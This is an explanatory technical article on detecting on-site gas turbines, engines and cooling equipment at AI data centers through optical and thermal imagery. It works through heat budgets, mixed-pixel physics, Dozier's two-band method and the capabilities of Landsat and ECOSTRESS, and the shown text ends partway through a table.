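# Thermal and optical imagery of on-site power and waste heat at AI data centers

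## What does a site that makes its own power look like from above, and where does its heat go?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computer chips that train and run AI models, and the largest ones draw as much electricity as a city. Most take it from the public grid, but a growing number make some or all of it themselves, usually by burning natural gas in turbines or piston engines near the computing halls. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter. The generators are large, stand mostly outdoors and run hot. The computing halls also give off heat, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Cameras on satellites, aircraft and drones can therefore record the shapes of a site's machines in ordinary photographs and the warmth of their surfaces in thermal infrared images. Thermal infrared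 is the radiation that objects emit because they are warm.

Residents, regulators and lawyers use such views to check permits. In early 2025, the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) applied for a permit for 15 permanent gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, flew over the site twice and found 35 turbines operating, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Investors can buy site-by-site estimates from research firms such as SemiAnalysis and Cleanview. Researchers who study AI want to know how much computing capacity exists and where. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute works largely from satellite images and permits. The institute estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December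 2026. Some proposed international agreements on AI would use the same kind of imagery to check compliance.

On-site gas power at data centers was rare in 2024. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a Cleanview report from June 2026, Thomas counted about 2 gigawatts (GW) operating at US data centers, three quarters of it xAI's, and expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. The total grew faster than that. By late 2026 Cleanview had counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Announced plans are much larger and much less certain. Cleanview's total for the United States is over 115 GW. The energy consultancy BloombergNEF has 165 GW, which EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) describes as proposals, not a forecast. Martos counted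 189 GW in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an August 2026 analysis for the non-profit Global Energy Monitor. The trackers' figures for capacity under construction are much closer, with 16.9 GW from Martos and 15.8 GW from Cleanview.

### The equipment, in order of energy flow

A single satellite image of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, shows gas turbines in one corner, substations in another, and rows of cooling machines around the computing halls. The turbines total 360 megawatts (MW), according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Other operators put the turbines and the halls on separate sites. SpaceXAI's newer turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, and supply the Colossus 2 halls across the state line in Memphis, so an image of the halls alone would leave out the main power plant.

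A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot mixture to spin a shaft that drives a generator. Solar Turbines' *Titan 130*, a mid-sized industrial model, produces 16.53 MW and burns 10,160 kilojoules of fuel for each kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so about 35% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. The rest becomes heat, most of which leaves in the exhaust, at about 56 kilograms of gas a second and 490 °C. The larger *Titan 350* produces 38 MW at about 40% efficiency, with the same exhaust temperature. GE Vernova's mobile TM2500, which crews can install in about 14 days, produces about 34.5 MW at 35% to 40% efficiency, depending on the version. The exhaust from Siemens' SGT-800, a bigger industrial turbine, is 541 to 565 °C.

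Most of these machines run in simple cycle, sending their hot exhaust straight up a stack. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust first boils water for a steam turbine. This second stage raises the SGT-800's efficiency from about 40% to between 54% and 59%, and makes the exhaust leaving the stack far cooler. Newsroom America reports that few of the planned data center plants will have it. Developers are in a hurry, so thermal images will show plants releasing waste heat at close to the highest temperature they can.

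A **reciprocating engine** drives its generator with pistons, like a very large truck engine, and wastes less fuel than a turbine. Caterpillar's G3520H converts 45.3% of its fuel energy into electricity, according to a data sheet from the equipment dealer Finning. INNIO (2023) lists about 46% for its 4.5 MW Jenbacher J624. Engine exhaust is also cooler than turbine exhaust, at 394 °C for the G3520H and 418 °C for a 2.4 MW engine in Jenbacher's *JMS 616 GS-N.L*. Engines also produce less exhaust. Per megawatt of electricity, that Jenbacher engine emits 5.7 tonnes an hour, compared with 12.3 tonnes for the Titan 130 turbine.

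Much of an engine's waste heat also leaves through radiators, which are banks of finned tubes with fans, beside the engine or on its roof. The cooling circuits of the G3520H carry off about 1,690 kilowatts. Its exhaust releases 1,092 kilowatts as it cools to 120 °C, and a few hundred more as it cools to air temperature, so the two routes carry fairly similar amounts of heat. The radiators run much cooler than the stack. INNIO rates its engines for supplying hot water at 90 °C, with water returning at 70 °C, which gives an idea of how warm the cooling circuits get.

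Each engine is small, so an engine plant has many of them. SemiAnalysis describes a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where OpenAI will use more than five hundred Jenbacher engines. Such plants can also start up with little public notice. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) shows four finished blocks of gas engines at a plant in West Jordan, Utah, that is one of the largest of its kind in operation but had received almost no press coverage.

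Most data centers, whatever their main supply, also keep rows of diesel generators for power cuts. The exhaust of a common 2 MW model, Caterpillar's *3516C* (2016), reaches 400 °C at the stack, about as hot as that of a gas engine. But standby diesels run only for tests and emergencies, so on most days they are cold metal boxes. (How analysts tell all these machines apart by eye is the matter of a later section.)

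**Transformers.** Transformers raise the voltage of electricity after it leaves the generators and lower it before it enters the buildings. The largest are in a substation, which in the United States usually looks from above like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. A large transformer loses around 1% or less of the power passing through it. Under load, its oil-filled tank is some tens of degrees warmer than the surrounding air, which a nearby thermal camera can detect, but it adds little to the site's total heat.

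The chips in the data halls do no lasting mechanical work, so all the electricity they take in ends up as heat. Air or water carries this heat away from the racks, typically at 30 to 50 °C. The roof is insulated, so its temperature depends mostly on the sun and the weather.

**Cooling machines.** A few common types of heat rejection equipment move this heat outdoors. A chiller is a large refrigerator. Its compressor makes the refrigerant hot enough to release heat into outside air even on a hot day, and fans blow that air over the hot coils. A dry cooler has no compressor and blows outside air over pipes of warm water. Air leaves either machine perhaps 10 to 15 °C warmer than it entered. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which absorbs heat without much rise in temperature, so the moist air coming out can be close to the temperature of the surrounding air.

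Most AI data centers need so much cooling equipment that some of it sits around the buildings or on the roofs. In Abilene, Epoch AI found rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Amazon's standard building is one exception. It can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

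### A heat budget for 100 megawatts

Suppose a site generates 100 MW in simple-cycle turbines that are 35% efficient. The turbines burn fuel at a rate of 100 ÷ 0.35, or about 285 MW. About 185 MW of this leaves the generators as heat. The other 100 MW leaves as electricity, which also turns into heat, nearly all of it in the data halls. The whole 285 MW therefore ends up as heat in the surroundings, almost two thirds of it from the generators.

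Six Titan 130 turbines produce 99 MW from 280 MW of fuel, leaving 181 MW of waste heat, most of it in the exhaust. Each turbine emits 56 kilograms of exhaust a second. A kilogram of this gas releases about 1.07 kilojoules per degree as it cools by 475 degrees, from 490 °C to an outdoor temperature of 15 °C. That comes to nearly 29 MW per stack, or about 172 MW for the six. The remaining 9 MW or so escapes from casings, oil coolers and generators.

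| Where the heat leaves | Heat | What carries it | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six turbine stacks | about 172 MW | 0.34 tonnes of exhaust a second | 490 °C |
| Casings, oil coolers, generators | about 9 MW | surrounding air | some tens of degrees above outdoor air |
| Data halls, through dry coolers | about 99 MW | 10 tonnes of air a second | about 10 °C above outdoor air |

The last row follows from how much heat air can absorb. A kilogram of air takes up roughly one kilojoule for each degree Celsius of warming, so removing 100 MW with a 10 °C rise takes about 10 tonnes of air every second, some thirty times the mass of gas that goes up the stacks. That air passes through hundreds of fans spread over a large area. Cooling towers show even less warmth. If evaporation removed all the heat, 100 MW would turn about 40 kilograms of water a second into vapor, which carries the heat away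 without being hot.

The generators' heat leaves through a handful of openings, each a few meters across, and is far hotter than anything natural on the ground except a fire or a volcano. The heat from computing is spread over a much larger area. Midday summer sun delivers about one kilowatt per square meter, so 100 MW equals the sunlight falling on ten hectares. A campus of dark roofs and parking lots may absorb that much on any clear day.

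Epoch AI assumes that at peak a whole facility draws 1.2 to 1.4 times the power its computing equipment uses (its IT power). On that assumption, the computing equipment gets 71 to 83 MW of the 100 MW, and cooling and other overheads use the rest. These overheads affect where some of the heat appears, since a chiller's compressor warms the air outdoors rather than in the hall, but they do not change the total.

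Engines would change the picture more. At 45% efficiency, an engine plant burns about 222 MW of fuel to generate 100 MW of electricity. The remaining 122 MW or so becomes waste heat, and only around half of that goes up the stacks. The exhaust therefore carries roughly a third as much heat as that of a turbine plant with the same output, and it leaves at a lower temperature through many more pipes.

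### Optical and thermal images

An optical image records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a cloudless sky, and it shows a machine equally well whether or not the machine is running. The detail a viewer can make out depends mainly on pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers (most sources call this "resolution"). The LM2500XPRESS, one of the types of turbine unit at Abilene, measures 28.5 by 3 meters, according to GE Vernova's *Proven flexibility, technology and performance*. With 30-centimeter pixels, it is about 95 pixels long and 10 wide, enough to show a stack and an air intake. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10-meter pixels, it is about three pixels long and less than one wide. Epoch AI uses both kinds of image. It wants pixels of 30 centimeters or smaller to count the fans on a cooling unit, and it uses Sentinel-2, which passes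 often, to date when land is cleared and roofs appear.

Thermal imaging works without sunlight, but clouds block it, as they do optical imaging. Every object emits infrared radiation. The hotter the object, the more it emits and the shorter the wavelength at which its emission peaks. An object at ordinary outdoor temperatures emits most strongly near 10 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), in the long-wave infrared band (about 8 to 14 micrometers). A surface at 490 °C emits most strongly near 4 micrometers, in the mid-wave band (about 3 to 5 micrometers).

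Hot machinery stands out far more in the mid-wave infrared than in the long-wave. A surface at 490 °C is about 20 times as bright as the same area of ground at 27 °C when viewed at 10 micrometers, in the long-wave band, and nearly 1,500 times as bright at 4 micrometers, in the mid-wave band. Mid-wave sensors are therefore much better at picking out a small, very hot object, while long-wave sensors suit the small temperature differences between a warm roof and a cool field. The drawback of the mid-wave band is that reflected sunlight mixes with the emitted radiation by day.

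Thermal images from space also have larger pixels than optical ones, partly because a telescope's blur grows in proportion to the wavelength. At 10 micrometers, the blur is about 20 times as wide as in green light. A drone avoids the problem by flying close. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to find out whether a data center is operating and exactly what types of cooling and power equipment it has.

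A thermal sensor measures radiation, and converting that to a temperature requires an assumption about the surface. The usual first step is to report the brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the radiation recorded in the pixel. Real surfaces give off less than a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and the fraction they give off is called their emissivity. Water, plants, concrete and most paints have emissivities above 0.9, so their brightness temperatures are close to their true temperatures. Bare, shiny metal may have an emissivity of 0.3 or lower, and it also reflects radiation from whatever is above it, which is often a very cold sky. Under a clear, dry sky, a bare metal roof at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.3 can have a brightness temperature of about −13 °C in the long-wave band.

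Data centers and power plants have plenty of such metal in their roofs, ducts and exhaust stacks. A patch that looks cold in a thermal image may be warm steel, and two neighboring roofs at the same temperature can look 20 or 30 degrees apart. Comparing a surface with itself on another date is safer than comparing it with a different material next to it.

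## How much does a hot exhaust stack change one pixel of a thermal image?

The exhaust stack of a running gas turbine is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings, but it fills only a tiny part of a pixel on most thermal satellites. The opening of a stack 2 m wide covers about 3 of the 10,000 square meters in a pixel 100 m wide. The sensor records one blended value for the whole pixel, and the stack raises that value by about a third of a degree in the long-wave infrared and about ten degrees in the mid-wave.

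### Planck's law and the mixed pixel

Planck's law gives the radiation that a perfect emitter gives off at each wavelength:

B(λ, T) = c₁ ÷ [λ⁵ × (exp(c₂ ÷ λT) − 1)]

Here λ is the wavelength in micrometers, T is the temperature in kelvins (K, degrees Celsius plus 273), c₁ is 119,100,000 and c₂ is 14,388. B is the radiance in watts per square meter, per steradian (a unit of solid angle) and per micrometer of wavelength. Near 300 K (27 °C), radiance grows roughly as the twelfth power of temperature at 4 micrometers, but only between the fourth and fifth power at 10.9 micrometers, so hot machinery stands out much more in the mid-wave band.

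A mixed pixel contains surfaces at different temperatures. If a hot surface fills a fraction p of the pixel, the radiance of the whole is:

L = p × B(λ, hot) + (1 − p) × B(λ, background)

Radiances blend in proportion to area. Temperatures do not, so the last step is to run Planck's law backwards to get the pixel's brightness temperature:

T = c₂ ÷ [λ × ln(1 + c₁ ÷ λ⁵L)]

These equations treat every surface as a perfect emitter and ignore the air in between.

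### A stack opening 2 m wide

Suppose a stack has an opening 2 m wide at 770 K (497 °C), and the ground is at 300 K. The stack temperature is close to the 490 °C exhaust of the Titan 130 turbine from Solar Turbines. xAI had four 16 MW mobile versions of this turbine in Memphis, according to *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the county health department. The 2 m width is an assumption. At the Titan's exhaust flow, gas would leave an opening of that size at nearly 40 meters a second, and many stacks are wider. The effect on a large pixel grows with the area of the opening, so a 3 m stack would have a little over twice the effect.

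For a 100 m pixel at 10.9 micrometers, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The opening covers π × 1² = 3.14 square meters, so p = 3.14 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000314.
2. Planck's law gives a radiance of 170.0 for the opening and 9.62 for the ground.
3. The opening adds 0.000314 × (170.0 − 9.62) = 0.050, which brings the pixel to 9.67.
4. A perfect emitter has that radiance at 300.35 K, so the stack has raised the pixel by 0.35 K.

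At 4 micrometers, the opening has a radiance of 1,099 and the ground only 0.72. The opening fills the same tiny fraction of the pixel but adds 0.35, almost half the ground's radiance, which raises the pixel's apparent temperature to 310 K.

| Pixel width | Share of pixel filled by the opening | Rise at 10.9 micrometers | Rise at 4 micrometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.03% | 0.35 K | 10 K |
| 70 m | 0.06% | 0.7 K | 18 K |
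| 3.5 m | 26% | 173 K | 297 K |

In the last row, the mid-wave pixel reads 597 K, provided that the sensor does not saturate (reach the top of its range). This is well below the true 770 K because three quarters of the pixel is ground.

The table's values also apply only if the whole opening falls within one pixel. If the stack sits at the corner where four pixels meet, its effect is split among them, and a 100 m long-wave pixel gains only 0.09 K. Blur in the telescope has a similar effect. If it spread the opening's radiation evenly over four of the 3.5 m pixels, each would read about 486 K at 4 micrometers.

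A turbine radiates very little of its waste heat from the stack opening. Over all wavelengths, a perfect emitter gives off σT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 770 K that is about 20 kilowatts (kW) per square meter, or just over 60 kW for the whole opening. A Titan 130 at full power produces about 30 MW of waste heat, so the opening radiates about 0.2% of it. Nearly all the rest leaves as hot gas. The radiation depends on the opening's width and temperature, not directly on how much gas comes out, so two turbines with quite different outputs could look the same if their exhaust temperatures and stacks matched.

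### Coolers 15 degrees above their surroundings

Chillers and dry coolers are much cooler than a stack but cover far more ground. Suppose their surfaces are at 315 K, 15 K above the surroundings, and fill a fifth of a 100 m pixel, or 2,000 square meters. At 10.9 micrometers, their radiance is 11.9, compared with 9.62 for the surroundings. The pixel's average radiance is 0.2 × 11.9 + 0.8 × 9.62 = 10.08, which corresponds to 303.1 K. Multiplying the temperature difference by the fraction of the pixel covered gives nearly the same increase, 0.2 × 15 K = 3 K, because radiance rises almost linearly with temperature over small differences.

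In a long-wave image, the coolers have as much effect as nine turbine stacks in the same pixel. In the mid-wave band, at 4 micrometers, they add 3.6 K, about a third of what a single stack adds. A pixel that is warmer than its surroundings by a similar amount in both bands probably contains a large, slightly warm surface, while one that is much warmer in the mid-wave band may contain something small and very hot.

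### Dozier's two-band method

Jeff Dozier, a geographer working at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), used that difference to measure hot surfaces smaller than a pixel. The mixed-pixel equation has three unknowns: the temperature of the hot surface, the fraction of the pixel it fills, and the temperature of the background. His method, in NOAA's *Satellite Identification of Surface Radiant Temperature Fields of Subpixel Resolution* (1980), takes the background temperature from neighboring pixels. Writing the equation once for each band then gives two equations with two unknowns, which a computer can solve by searching for values that satisfy both. In Dozier's example, the background is 285 K and the pixel reads 325 K in the mid-wave band and 307 K in the long-wave. The solution is a surface at 371 K filling a fifth of the pixel. A journal version followed in 1981,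 the date most later work gives for the method.

The first targets were industrial. *Identification of Subresolution High Temperature Sources Using a Thermal IR Sensor* (Matson and Dozier, 1981) used night images with 1.1 km pixels from the NOAA-6 weather satellite. Steel plants around Detroit appeared clearly at 3.8 micrometers and hardly at all at 11, and temperatures in the two bands differed by 24 to 26 K. The method gave estimates of 463 to 521 K for the plants' hot surfaces and roughly 5,000 to 16,000 square meters for their area. For a gas flare in the Persian Gulf region, it gave 790 K and about 800 square meters. The flare's temperature is close to that of turbine exhaust, but its area is about 250 times that of a 2 m stack opening.

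Matson and Dozier advised treating a high mid-wave reading as noise unless the long-wave reading had risen at least slightly too. With a single stack in a 100 m pixel, the long-wave rise is only 0.35 K, and the method has to divide that small number into a size and a temperature. Small errors in the background then have large effects:

| Assumed background (true value 300 K) | Temperature found | Area found | Power radiated |
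|---|---|---|---|
| 299.8 K | about 660 K | 7 square meters | 76 kW |
| 300.0 K | 770 K | 3.1 square meters | 63 kW |
| 300.2 K | about 1,170 K | 0.6 square meters | 64 kW |
| 300.4 K | no solution | no solution | no solution |

The last row fails because the pixel appears colder than its background in the long-wave band, and no hot surface can explain that.

Wildfire researchers have encountered both problems in real data. Peterson and Wang, in *A sub-pixel-based calculation of fire radiative power from MODIS observations*, tested a version of the method on 1 km pixels from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites. An error of 1 K in the long-wave background changed the calculated area of California fires by 122% on average, and occasionally by a factor of ten or more. An error of 5 K in the mid-wave background changed it by only 23%. For fires in and around Texas in September 2011, 17.6%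 of the fire pixels were unusable because the estimated background was warmer than the fire pixel itself.

Giglio and Kendall (2001), in *Application of the Dozier retrieval to wildfire characterization*, estimated typical random errors of ±100 K in temperature and ±50% in area for fires that fill more than 0.5% of a pixel. They expected larger errors for smaller fires. The stack in the example fills 0.03% of its pixel, about a sixteenth of that threshold.

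The estimate of total radiated power is more reliable than the estimate of either size or temperature. If the method overestimates the surface's temperature, it also underestimates its area, and the two errors partly cancel, as in the last column of the table. Peterson and Wang found the same with fires, where the 1 K error that changed the area by 122% changed the radiated power by 38%. For a turbine, though, even an exact figure would cover only the 0.2% of waste heat that the opening radiates.

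The method also assumes exactly two temperatures, whereas a power plant has stacks, ducts, casings, radiators and roofs at many. With such a mixture, the result depends on the choice of bands. *Effect of wavelength selection on characterization of fire size and temperature* (Giglio and Justice, 2003) examined this problem for fires. Both bands must cover exactly the same ground at the same moment, and neither may saturate. The mid-wave channel on NOAA-6 saturated at 321 K, which some gas flares exceeded even when blended into a 1.1 km pixel. The mid-wave channel on MODIS measures up to about 500 K.

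Newer methods relax some of these conditions. *Real-time physics inversion for retrieval of sub-pixel wildfire temperatures from VSWIR imaging* (2026) uses many bands from visible light to the short-wave infrared (about 1 to 2.5 micrometers) and fits a spread of temperatures instead of a single one. If a band saturates in a pixel, the software ignores that band for that pixel and uses the others. The team processed data from 168 aircraft passes over fires and also merged the 5 m pixels into 60 m ones to imitate a satellite. Flames are usually hotter than turbine exhaust and cover more ground, so good results on fires may not carry over to a single stack.

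### Why the hot gas hardly shows

Even if nearly all the heat leaves in the gas, a thermal image shows little of it. A hot solid emits at every infrared wavelength, but exhaust gas is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, which emit almost nothing in the infrared. The carbon dioxide and water vapor in the exhaust do emit, but mainly in narrow ranges of wavelength, and the same two gases in the air above absorb in those ranges. Satellite designers therefore pick bands in which air is transparent, and hot exhaust is nearly transparent in those bands too.

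*Infrared hyperspectral imaging of ship plumes*, an SPIE paper by a team from the camera maker Telops, describes close-range mid-wave infrared images of a working ferry. The chimneys were clearly warm in the ordinary thermal image, but the exhaust had very little contrast. The gas was visible in the detailed spectrum the camera recorded for each pixel. Hot carbon dioxide emitted strongly near 4.2 and 4.4 micrometers, on either side of the wavelengths that carbon dioxide in the air absorbs most.

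In *Hyperspectral Imaging of a Turbine Engine Exhaust Plume*, Bowen (2009) used a similar instrument on a small jet engine. Even 11 meters of air absorbed noticeably in the band, and a satellite measures through the entire atmosphere. Bowen's gas temperatures differed from thermometer readings by up to 212 K on average, which he attributed to the simplicity of his model. Mitchell, Jellison and colleagues released gas plumes in front of sky and land and found that the temperature and evenness of the background also affected whether a spectrometer could detect them.

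The warm air from cooling equipment is even harder to see, since it is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. In *Remote technology sees through ice, snow and hot air* (2008), an article from the Rochester Institute of Technology, the institute's Carl Salvaggio said that "you can't see hot air". His team was developing ways for the US Department of Energy to estimate the output of foreign power plants from their cooling towers, and planned to use the temperatures of fan blades, supports and motors. A satellite image of a data center also shows the fans and casings of the coolers, and parts of the coils between the blades. These surfaces may be less than 15 K warmer than their surroundings, so the 3 K in the example is probably somewhat high.

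### Viewing angle, caps and shiny metal

The stack example assumes a satellite directly overhead and a clear view down the opening. From an angle, the opening looks narrower and is farther away, so each pixel covers more ground. On flat ground, the fraction of the pixel that the opening fills shrinks with the cube of the cosine of the angle. At 30 degrees from the vertical, that fraction is 65% of its overhead value, and the 0.35 K becomes 0.23 K.

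At 30 degrees, the line of sight also stops higher up, meeting the far wall of a 2 m wide stack no more than 3.5 m below the rim, where the metal may be cooler than it is deeper down. A wall or neighboring machine can completely hide a low or recessed opening. On a cooling tower, the cylindrical shroud around each fan can hide part of the opening. The program in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015), which estimates heat output from thermal images, traces lines of sight to calculate how much of the opening the shroud hides.

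A **rain cap** is a metal cover that keeps water out of a stack. Some are hinged flaps that the exhaust pushes open. If a cap is fixed above the opening, the satellite sees only the top of the cap, which the exhaust heats from below and the wind cools from above. A cap as wide as the opening and at 450 K would raise a 100 m pixel by 0.4 K at 4 micrometers, compared with 10 K for an open stack, and by less than 0.1 K at 10.9 micrometers. The sound-absorbing panels of a **silencer** may also block the view down the stack, but they reduce the signal less because they sit in the exhaust and are about as hot as the gas.

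Bare metal weakens the signal further because it emits poorly. A flat steel plate at 770 K with an emissivity of 0.3 would add about 0.09 K to the long-wave pixel and 3.4 K to the mid-wave one. The opening of a deep stack, however, comes close to a perfect emitter, because radiation bounces between the inner walls before escaping and each bounce adds some of the wall's own emission.

How closely a cavity behaves like a perfect emitter depends on its shape and the view. *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2007) compared a computer model of a cooling tower with infrared images from a helicopter, and reports that treating such a cavity as a perfect emitter does not always give an accurate temperature. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) calculated corrections of about 1 to 9 K for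 the shape of the tower and its moist plume. An error of that size is minor for a stack at 770 K, but it could be more than half the signal for a cooling unit only 15 K warmer than its surroundings.

Metal also affects the background. SatVu, a British company with mid-wave satellites, first tested its camera at night from a light aircraft. In the images in eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, buildings in the port of Birkenhead appear black, probably because they have metal roofs. A stack beside such a roof would stand out clearly, but an analyst who used the roof as the background would get the roof's temperature wrong.

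### Sunlight, weather and the ground

In a daytime mid-wave image, reflected sunlight can be comparable to the stack's signal. At 4 micrometers, ground that reflects 10% of the midday sun adds about 0.26 to a pixel's radiance, and the stack adds 0.35. Surfaces also differ in how much they reflect. Peterson and Wang use an emissivity of 0.95 at 4 micrometers for green forest and cite 0.86 for dry grassland, so the grass reflects nearly three times as much. Under a midday sun, dry grass would read about 5 K warmer than forest at the same temperature, which is half the effect of the stack. Matson and Dozier used night images to avoid reflected sunlight.

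Sunlight is a greater problem at shorter wavelengths, even though at 2.2 micrometers a surface at 770 K emits about 600,000 times as much as ground at 300 K. Short-wave images can still help find hot industry by day. *FusionNet* (2025), a machine-learning system for finding cement plants in China, performed better with short-wave infrared than with thermal bands alone, and reached 90.6% accuracy with both. But rock and dust also reflect short-wave infrared in distinctive ways, so the system may have detected minerals as well as hot kilns.

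Water vapor dims long-wave radiation more than mid-wave. According to Peterson and Wang, 87% of the radiation at 11 micrometers and 96% at 4 micrometers reaches space in typical summer humidity, compared with 93% and 98% in drier air. A slanted view increases the loss because the radiation passes through more air. These losses would weaken the stack's signal only slightly, but they differ between the two bands, which Dozier's method compares. When Peterson and Wang assumed summer humidity for California fires that had burned in dry air, their estimates of fire area were on average 69% higher than those based on the measured humidity.

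Thick cloud blocks the view completely and looks dark because its top is cold, as over the Persian Gulf in the NOAA-6 images. Thin or broken cloud can be more misleading because it may lower the temperatures measured in neighboring pixels, which makes the background seem colder than it is.

Wind has little effect deep inside a stack, where fast exhaust keeps the walls hot, but it cools casings, caps and roofs. A machine's outer surfaces may therefore look cooler on a windy day at the same output. Wind can also carry heat away when cooling fans are off. Aleman and Garrett note that some sites run cooling towers for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans stopped, while wind and rising warm air keep some air moving through them.

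**Ground temperature.** A stack changes a cold pixel more than a warm one because cold ground emits less radiation. The table shows the results for a 100 m pixel with three backgrounds, excluding reflected sunlight.

| Background | Rise at 10.9 micrometers | Rise at 4 micrometers |
|---|---|---|
| Desert ground in the afternoon, 330 K (57 °C) | 0.27 K | 4.6 K |
| Mild conditions, 300 K (27 °C) | 0.35 K | 10 K |
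| Frozen ground at night, 270 K (−3 °C) | 0.48 K | 23 K |

The same stack changes a mid-wave pixel five times as much over frozen ground at night as over hot desert by day, but it changes a long-wave pixel less than twice as much. Many of the new gas-powered sites are in Texas and other hot, sunny places, where a summer afternoon is about the worst time to look for a stack and a clear winter night is about the best.

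### Detectable and recognizable

A signal is **detectable** if it is larger than the sensor's random noise. Engineers express that noise as a temperature difference, called the noise level or NEdT. The thermal channels of NOAA-6 had a noise level of 0.12 K at best. A sensor with that noise level and 100 m pixels could detect the stack's 0.35 K signal, which is about three times the noise.

To be **recognizable**, a signal must also exceed the natural differences between neighboring pixels, which are usually much larger than the noise. Grass, gravel, asphalt and bare soil warm and cool at different rates and have different emissivities. Peterson and Wang found daytime variations of more than 10 K over very short distances in the mountainous terrain of the California fires they studied. Flat industrial land at night should vary far less, but rarely by less than a third of a degree.

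One common test counts a pixel as unusual if it is two or three standard deviations warmer than the scene average, where the standard deviation measures how much the pixels typically vary. *Detection of Geothermal Anomalies in Hydrothermal Systems Using ASTER Data* applies both cutoffs to a night image of volcanic ground in the Azores. Suppose the long-wave standard deviation around a data center is 1 K. A pixel must then be 3 K warmer than average to pass the three-deviation cutoff. One stack adds only 0.35 K and four stacks in one pixel add 1.4 K, so neither passes. The coolers, at 3.1 K, barely pass if their surfaces are in fact 15 K warmer than the surroundings. A mid-wave sensor with the same pixel size would register 10 K from one stack at night, which is far above the cutoff if the ground varies by a similar amount in that band.

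A pixel can pass the test without containing a machine. A scene 10 km by 10 km has 10,000 pixels, each 100 m wide. If their temperatures followed a bell curve, about 13 would pass the three-deviation cutoff by chance, and about 230 would pass a two-deviation cutoff. In real scenes, dark roofs, other factories and ponds that stay warm at night can also pass.

Fires in coal waste suggest that a hot spot needs to be several degrees warmer than its surroundings to be detected. In Silesia, Poland, old heaps of coal waste smolder for years. *Environmental influence of gaseous emissions from self-heating coal waste dumps in Silesia* reports that intense fires in these heaps can generally be detected in Landsat images when the surface is 6 to 14 °C warmer than the background. The researchers chose images with snow on the ground because hot patches melt the snow above them and are easier to see.

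Averaging images from many dates reduces the effects of sensor noise and passing weather, but not a permanent difference between gravel and grass. An analyst can remove much of that difference by comparing a pixel with earlier images of the same pixel. At a new power plant, however, construction replaces soil and plants with concrete, gravel and steel, which can change the pixel's temperature by several degrees before anyone starts a turbine. It is therefore more useful to compare images taken after construction, some with the machines on and some with them off.

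## What can Landsat and ECOSTRESS see of a data center's heat?

Landsat and ECOSTRESS, two American sources of free thermal images, have pixels about as wide as a football field is long. On a clear night, either could show a large bank of running coolers as a patch a few degrees warmer than its surroundings. A single turbine stack affects their thermal readings less than a change from grass to gravel does. There appears to be no published Landsat or ECOSTRESS detection of a gas turbine or engine plant at a data center. Researchers have mostly used public thermal data to study whether data centers warm the land around them, and two groups reached opposite conclusions in 2026.

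### Pixels, bands and passing times

NASA and the US Geological Survey (USGS) run Landsat. Landsat 8, launched in 2013, and Landsat 9, launched in 2021, each carry a thermal sensor with two long-wave bands, near 10.9 and 12 micrometers, and no mid-wave band. The thermal pixels are 100 m wide. USGS delivers them on a 30 m grid to match the optical bands, so a downloaded image has about eleven pixels for each one the sensor measured. The extra pixels are interpolated and add no detail, so an apparent hot spot with a smooth, rounded edge may be a single measurement.

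The specification allowed 0.4 K of noise, but the sensors achieve about 0.05 K in orbit. The 0.35 K from the 2 m stack in the earlier example is seven times that noise, so natural differences in the ground, rather than sensor noise, are the obstacle to detecting it.

Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each pass over a given place every 16 days, eight days apart. Daytime passes come at about 10 a.m. local solar time and night passes at about 10 p.m., but USGS records night passes only for selected places or on request. The archive for a typical data center therefore has hundreds of images taken on sunny mornings and very few taken at night.

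ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station since 2018, mainly measures how plants respond to a lack of water. It has pixels of about 70 m and five long-wave bands between 8 and 12.5 micrometers, though a storage fault limited it to three bands from 2019 to 2023. The station's orbit is not synchronized with the sun, so each day's passes come roughly 20 minutes earlier than the last and cover every hour of the day and night over about two months. An analyst can therefore find images taken at 3 a.m. without having to request them.

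ECOSTRESS images a site at irregular intervals, with gaps of one to five days or more, and has no coverage beyond about 53 degrees north, which excludes the data centers of northern Scandinavia. Its images can also be out of position by several pixels. Software corrects this by matching each scene to a reference map, which is harder at night, when the ground shows less contrast. An analyst has to check the alignment before attributing a warm pixel to a row of turbines rather than the coolers beside it.

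NASA designed ECOSTRESS for a one-year mission. It was still returning data in 2025, and NASA plans to retire the station itself around 2030.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' SDGSAT-1, launched in 2021, has much smaller thermal pixels, at 30 m. The same 2 m stack would add nearly 4 K to a pixel of that size in the long-wave band. Researchers can apply for the data free of charge, but the satellite returns only about every 11 days.

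| Mission | Thermal pixel | Long-wave bands | Noise level | Local time of passes | Typical revisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
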